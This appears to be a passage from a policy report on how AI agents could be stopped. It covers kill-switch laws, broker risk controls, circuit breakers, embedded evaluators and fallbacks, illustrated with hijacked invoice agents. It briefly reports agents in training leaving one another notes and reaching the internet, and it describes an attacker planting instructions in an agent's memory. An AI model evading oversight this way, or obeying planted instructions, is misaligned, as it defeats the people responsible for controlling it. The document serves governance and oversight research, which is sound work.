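| SAFE AI Act | Not specified in the outline | Yes, in an emergency | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Outline |
| California's recommendations | Verified containment plans | Yes, in an emergency | Independent testing | Awaiting legislation |

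The November 2026 elections have improved the prospects for such laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. AP still expects an uphill battle, partly because Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favor, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

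### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to be able to stop one. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act and the five Asian laws in the earlier table.

Seven of the forty entries have a binding stop, but that proportion slightly understates what the law requires. Twelve of the forty are international agreements and principles, technical standards, or companies' own policies and voluntary commitments. Another thirteen are state companion-chatbot laws, which all address the same narrow problem. Counting those thirteen as one leaves sixteen national and regional entries, seven of which have a binding stop.

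What the seven cover is more worrying than how few there are. Only three (the EU's Act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law) provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The others suspend a service, revoke a licence or end a violation. Perez finds the same omissions in almost all of them:

- **Where to stop.** No instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips beneath them or the power supply.
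- **In what order.** An agent may need stopping in several places, but no instrument sets a sequence or makes anyone confirm that every part has stopped. In the EU, companies and authorities have to inform one another, sometimes within days, but not to act together.
- **What to preserve.** Only China's 2026 measures require a company to store its records when it stops a service.
- **Who judges the danger.** The trigger usually depends on the company's own assessment or on a breach that someone has already found. Korea's emergency power and Vietnam's transitional one are the exceptions.
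- **When to restart.** No instrument gives a full answer.

No law obliges the developer, operator and bank behind an invoice agent to stop it together. That gap would be hard to fill during an emergency, when they would have to rely on voluntary cooperation, much as the organisations that contained the Conficker worm did. The worm spread to computers around the world from November 2008, and containing it took antivirus companies, internet service providers and the bodies that manage web addresses. One participant later said that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, "because they'd quit".

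Perez also points out that a bank or hospital may notice a problem before the developer does, but can stop only its own use of the model. It can't inspect the model, and even with evidence of a problem, it has no say in whether the model keeps running elsewhere. An airline, by contrast, can use its own engineers and flight data to challenge a manufacturer, and can rely on independent accident investigators.

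### Should a government be able to order a stop?

A shutdown order could do a lot of damage because hospitals, banks and power companies may come to depend on the same model, and their staff might learn of the order only when their agents stop working. Officials also have the opposite bias to the company in the earlier example, which bore all of the losses from stopping but only a tenth of the harm. An official who expects to be blamed for a disaster, but counts only a tenth of the losses a stop causes everyone else, would stop the agents at a 0.2 per cent chance of an attack instead of 2 per cent.

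The Kill Switch Act would require orders to be proportionate. Suspending one account or pattern of use would spare most customers, if the developer can identify the right account or pattern. Homeland Security would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but only when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do. The bill doesn't expressly require it to consider that risk again when it issues an order, which is when the risk matters most. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required the developer to consider that risk when deciding whether to shut down.

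Attackers might also try to use the shutdown system themselves by forging an order or stealing an administrator's login, which could cut off thousands of businesses at once. The bill limits this danger by leaving the switch with the company. Anadolu stresses that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. Developers can already disable keys and withdraw models, so the law would create few new controls for attackers to seize. It would still give them a new kind of order to forge, and companies would need a secure way to verify the orders they receive. The objection is much stronger against the proposed off-switches in chips.

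Political misuse is harder to guard against. A government could shut down a company that had criticised it, or threaten to. Under the Kill Switch Act, a member of the president's cabinet would decide whether an incident had occurred, after consulting two other officials who serve the president. The loss-of-control trigger could cover many ordinary malfunctions. A company that later won in court might already have lost its customers. The safeguards are a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and court review. It would help more than any of these if shutdown orders expired quickly and the government then had to show a judge fresh evidence.

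Without a shutdown law, however, the government can still use export controls, as it did in June. Perez notes that the directive on Fable 5 is unpublished and that the government has not stated its legal basis. A law with listed triggers, a report to Congress and a route to court would give a company more protection than that. Anthropic asked for a process set out in law. But the Kill Switch Act would not stop a government from using export controls again, so it would protect companies only if officials chose to use the Act instead.

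An order to a developer can't stop copies of a model that other people already have. The bill applies to companies that offer a model as an online service, so it wouldn't cover a developer that only published its weights. A cloud company that ran the same weights for customers could be covered if it earned enough from doing so. The most capable models mostly run on their developers' own servers, where an order would work, which is a good argument for having the power despite this gap. To stop copies on other people's machines, officials would need authority over whoever rents out the computers. SB 1047 would have extended shutdown duties to some operators of large computing clusters, and Perez wants governments to have emergency powers over infrastructure. Neither would help with a copy running in a country that refused to cooperate.

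## What could make a stop hold against commercial pressure?

In the earlier worst case, a one-day stop would cost the software company with 500 wholesalers $1 million, the same as its one-tenth share of the loss from the $10 million theft, so its threshold for stopping, *S*/(*bH*), was 100 per cent. To lower that threshold, somebody has to make the stop cheaper, make carrying on more expensive for the company, or make the decision for it. Other industries have tried most ways of doing this, and AI companies have started on one of them.

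### Controls that the customer can't change

Until 2011, some American stockbrokers let customers' trading programs send orders to the exchanges under the broker's identification code without going through the broker's own systems. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which ended the practice, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. It could place $720 million in orders in the two minutes before anyone noticed.

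Under the new rule, 15c3-5, the broker must check each order before it reaches the market and block any that exceeds a preset credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. The SEC wrote that a customer that controlled its own limits "in effect, would be policing itself". The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them.

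As an exception, a broker can sign over certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, but the original broker remains responsible for them. SEC staff later said such a customer must not be trading for its own account, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*.

Brokers aren't neutral either, since they earn commission on the orders they let through. The SEC gave them the controls because they also take on the immediate financial risk of every order. If the commission matters more to them than the risk, the rule can fail, as it did at the broker Wedbush Securities.

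The SEC (2014) found that Wedbush had about 50 customers with this kind of access, who traded an average of 10 billion shares a month. Four-fifths of them used trading platforms that Wedbush didn't control, and many could change the risk settings themselves. Wedbush kept no record of the settings, so it couldn't tell when a customer had changed them. It had collected emails from many of the platforms' suppliers saying that Wedbush had exclusive control, which was untrue.

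Two of the three people mainly responsible for Wedbush's controls received bonuses that depended partly on their division's profits, and therefore largely on how much these customers traded. One received a $310,000 bonus on top of a $344,000 salary. They could rewrite the controls without asking the firm's president or its compliance chiefs. SEC staff had raised concerns with the firm twice in the two months before the rule took effect. Wedbush eventually admitted wrongdoing and paid a $2.44 million penalty, according to an SEC (2014) press release.

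### Could a gateway or cloud provider do the same job?

A company that runs a gateway for other firms' agents is in a similar position to the broker, because it can refuse a tool call that exceeds a limit. A cloud provider that only rents out servers is less suitable, because it may not be able to tell which traffic is a payment.

Both usually charge by usage, so they lose money when an agent stops. Suppose a gateway company receives 5 per cent of the invoice agents' fees, which is $10,000 a day or $2.5 million a year. If it bears none of the losses from a theft, it has no financial reason to stop the agents. If a law made it liable for a tenth of those losses, the same share as the software company, it would stop the agents once the chance of an attack reached 1 per cent.

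However, the software company might move to a more lenient gateway after a stop. If the gateway company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that, a stop costs it another $250,000 on average, and its threshold rises to 26 per cent. It would then be slower to stop the agents than a software company that stood to lose only a day's fees. The market access rule reduces this problem for brokers because it applies to all of them, so a customer can't switch to one that is allowed to skip the checks.

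Perez proposes that each party controlling a point where an agent can be stopped should have a legal duty to maintain the means to stop it there, and to use them when ordered. An agency could order gateways, companies that host models, and companies that rent out computing power to interrupt a specified activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give its reasons, limit disruption to other users, and specify the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that they have been met. The order would expire after a short time unless the agency showed a fresh need for it.

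Perez also wants a plan, made before the agent goes into use, that binds everyone who would have to cooperate in a stop. For the invoice agents, the plan would bind the developer, the software company, the gateway company and the banks.

An order would spare the gateway company from weighing its fees against the theft, and the company could truthfully tell its customer that it had no choice. But an order works only if the agency learns of the attack in time, and the companies most likely to notice the attack lose money by reporting it. More stopping points also give an impostor more people to deceive, so Perez wants each party to verify who sent a stop command and whether the sender has the authority to give it.

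### Stopping every rival at once

A company that stops alone may lose customers to a rival that carries on. Stock exchanges avoid this by halting together. US exchanges all stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A 13 per cent fall causes a second halt, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

The first limit tripped on four days in March 2020. The halts happened as planned, and the rule survived. No exchange had to decide whether to give up its trading fees, and none could win business by staying open. Prices never reached the second limit on those days, but that doesn't prove the halts calmed the market, since nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them.

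China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the scheme.

The usual explanation is that the two limits were too close together, at two percentage points apart compared with six in the American system. After the first halt, investors knew that a further two-point fall would leave them unable to sell until the next day, so they hurried to sell, and their selling caused that fall. A badly designed automatic stop can therefore cause the rush it was meant to prevent, and the authorities may abandon it as soon as it proves expensive.

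Agents have no equivalent of a public share index. The withdrawal of Fable 5 simultaneously stopped every business that relied on it, but businesses using other models could carry on. Banks might be the best place for a common limit on invoice agents, because they handle the payments whichever model or software company is involved. For example, if confirmed frauds passed a certain level, all banks could hold agents' first payments to new accounts for 24 hours.

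If a halt covered every rival, the software company would avoid the $500,000 it expects to lose when customers leave, so its threshold would fall from 100 to 50 per cent. If its contracts also excused it from paying compensation during an industry-wide halt, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

A common halt would also create problems. An operator that saw one coming might send its payments early, before anyone had checked them. Every wholesaler would need its manual procedures on the same day. Rivals that agreed to suspend their services might break competition law, so a regulator would probably have to set the rule.

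### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He committed Anthropic to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that external evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover all its uses of a model, or what its staff do when they see worrying behaviour. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but the history of the incident supports it. In late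 May, agents in training at OpenAI were leaving one another notes and reaching the internet, and an embedded evaluator might have asked why.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

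Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

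The companies choose their own evaluators, and sometimes pay them. Anthropic funds the work of Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic itself has proposed a stricter framework for a future law, which would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. The framework would also assign evaluators through a rating system, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one.

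None of the terms reported so far lets an evaluator order a stop. METR can tell the public that Anthropic ignored a warning, but it can't end the run. Its influence depends on what publicity would cost the company. We can add this to the threshold. If *F* is what the company would lose if its customers found out that it had carried on, and *d* is the probability that they would, stopping is worthwhile when

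*p* > *S*/(*bH* + *dF*).

If *F* is $4 million, as estimated earlier, the software company's threshold stays at 100 per cent when its customers would never find out. It falls to 33 per cent if there is a 50 per cent chance that they would find out, and to 20 per cent if they certainly would.

Embedded evaluators could also fill a gap in the public record, since they may see stops that a company considered and rejected, as well as stops it made without announcing them. Perez points out that Anthropic did not disclose until August that it had rolled back some of Mythos Preview's training in February and frozen some training environments in April.

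But a report that appears months later can't help during a ten-hour attack. The evaluators also work at the developers, not at the software company, so they would be unlikely to notice hijacked invoice agents. Perez would rely more on operators to notice them. Under his proposal, an operator of a high-risk system in the EU would report a serious incident to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of telling the provider first. If an operator gave credible evidence that a system may need to be stopped, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

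He also wants the law to give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and safety evidence, because current arrangements are voluntary and contractual. A company can presumably let a contract lapse once an evaluator becomes inconvenient.

### Who may stop, and who may restart

A company can also reduce what an employee expects to lose by ordering a needless stop. The clerk who expected to lose £1,000 waited until fraud was at least two-thirds likely. The company would have to cut that loss to about £10, perhaps equivalent to the embarrassment of explaining the stop to a colleague, to bring her threshold down to its official 2 per cent.

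US rules for offshore oil and gas, which regulators tightened after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, let anyone on a platform stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Everyone told to stop must do so at once. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" has decided that the danger is over, and that decision must be recorded in writing. Stopping work therefore takes much less authority than restarting it, which also seems right for an AI agent that can send payments.

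Giving people the right to stop doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Many airlines promise not to punish pilots for abandoning a landing, yet pilots still continue nearly all unstable approaches. Habit and the wish to finish the job can matter as much as fear of punishment, so managers may have to thank people for stops that turn out to be unnecessary, not just tolerate them.

OpenAI says it is strengthening its incident response plan with clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. In its post, OpenAI doesn't say who those people are, or whether the person who approves a restart may also be responsible for the run's schedule. It also doesn't promise to protect an employee who stops an expensive run by mistake. The 30-minute rule gives some protection in practice, because someone who pauses an activity after a severe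 alert is doing what the company expects.

According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most capable models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These laws cover reports to a superior or an official, but they would be less help to an engineer who had halted a training run on a hunch.

A company can also abolish an internal authority it created. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, before it began rewriting the framework the team had been responsible for. OpenAI described the move as streamlining ahead of a possible share listing. The remaining staff may do the work just as well, but the example shows that a stop has little protection if it depends on one department.

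Strict restart conditions may make staff slower to order a stop. Each extra day of downtime adds $500,000 in fees and compensation for the software company, so its staff may hesitate longer if they know a stop will last three days instead of one. A restart in stages would help. The agents could go back to matching invoices with purchase orders on the first afternoon, while payments stayed off until staff had found the cause.

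### Making the stop cheaper

All the arrangements so far put pressure on a company that finds stopping expensive. A narrower stop reduces the expense itself.

The attacker in the example has to send the money to an account the wholesalers haven't paid before. Suppose, as before, that three of each agent's 200 daily payments go to new or changed accounts. The software company could block only those. If it refunded its fees in proportion, the block would cost about $3,000 a day. That would lower its threshold to 0.3 per cent, so it would act on almost any credible warning.

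Perez wants the law to require delays, like the bank's hold on first payments, for actions that could do enough harm to justify them. The hold gives the company time to investigate without letting the theft grow, so the company has much less to gain by putting off a stop. He also recommends offline copies of essential records, so a business can keep working from data the agent couldn't have altered.

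When a narrow block isn't enough, a fallback can keep essential work going. ITPro reports that security specialists advise listing the AI models each important process relies on, along with the data and systems connected to them, and then planning a fallback for the most important processes. The wholesalers might print a list of unpaid bills each week, give a second person access to the bank, and have a clerk pay ten invoices by hand each month to stay in practice.

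Gartner's *First Take*, which advises companies on the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, recommends a local proxy that can swap one model for another. If the government shut down the first model, the business could switch to a second supplier or to a downloaded model on its own servers. That works well when the problem lies with the supplier. But if an attacker has planted false instructions in the agent's memory, the new model would read them too and might also follow them. The proxy should therefore switch automatically after an outage but wait for a person's approval after a safety stop.

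Perez wants fallbacks that don't depend on AI. While their AI systems were off, hospitals, banks and utilities would be legally required to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. Rules for each sector would set the minimum. The authority that orders stops would also need a fallback plan, so that it didn't rely on the system it was about to shut down. For physical equipment, he proposes a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use without a password.

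Fallbacks cost money even when nobody uses them. Suppose the software company pays $150,000 a year to keep a team ready to handle urgent bills by hand, and this saves $800,000 in compensation and lost customers each time there is a one-day stop. The team pays for itself if the company stops at least once every five years or so. After several years without a stop, whoever sets the budget will be tempted to cut the team, so customers have good reason to require it in their contracts and to take part in a drill.

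### The effect on the invoice agents

The table starts from the threshold of 100 per cent and applies each arrangement on its own.

| Arrangement | What it changes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway company liable for a tenth of the theft | Who decides, and so whose *S* and *b* count | 1%, or 26% if it fears losing the customer |
| Halt that covers all rivals | *S* falls to $500,000 | 50% |
| Evaluator whose report is certain to reach customers | Adds *F*, $4 million, to the cost of carrying on | 20% |
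| Protection for staff who stop wrongly | The clerk's own threshold | 2% for the clerk; the company's stays at 100% |
| Manual fallback | *S* falls to $200,000 | 20% |
| Block on payments to new or changed accounts | *S* falls to $3,000 | 0.3% |

Some of these measures reinforce one another. With both the fallback and the evaluator, the threshold is $200,000 / $5 million, or 4 per cent. Protecting the clerk achieves little if her managers have good financial reasons to overrule her, but it becomes valuable once the company's own threshold is low.

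The narrow block on new accounts does best by far, and the company could adopt it without a new law or a rival's agreement. But it works only if staff know what the attacker is trying to do. An attacker who controlled the agents might also copy the wholesalers' contracts or alter their records, and the block would not stop either. Staff would then have to shut the agents down completely, which would cost $1 million without a fallback or $200,000 with one.
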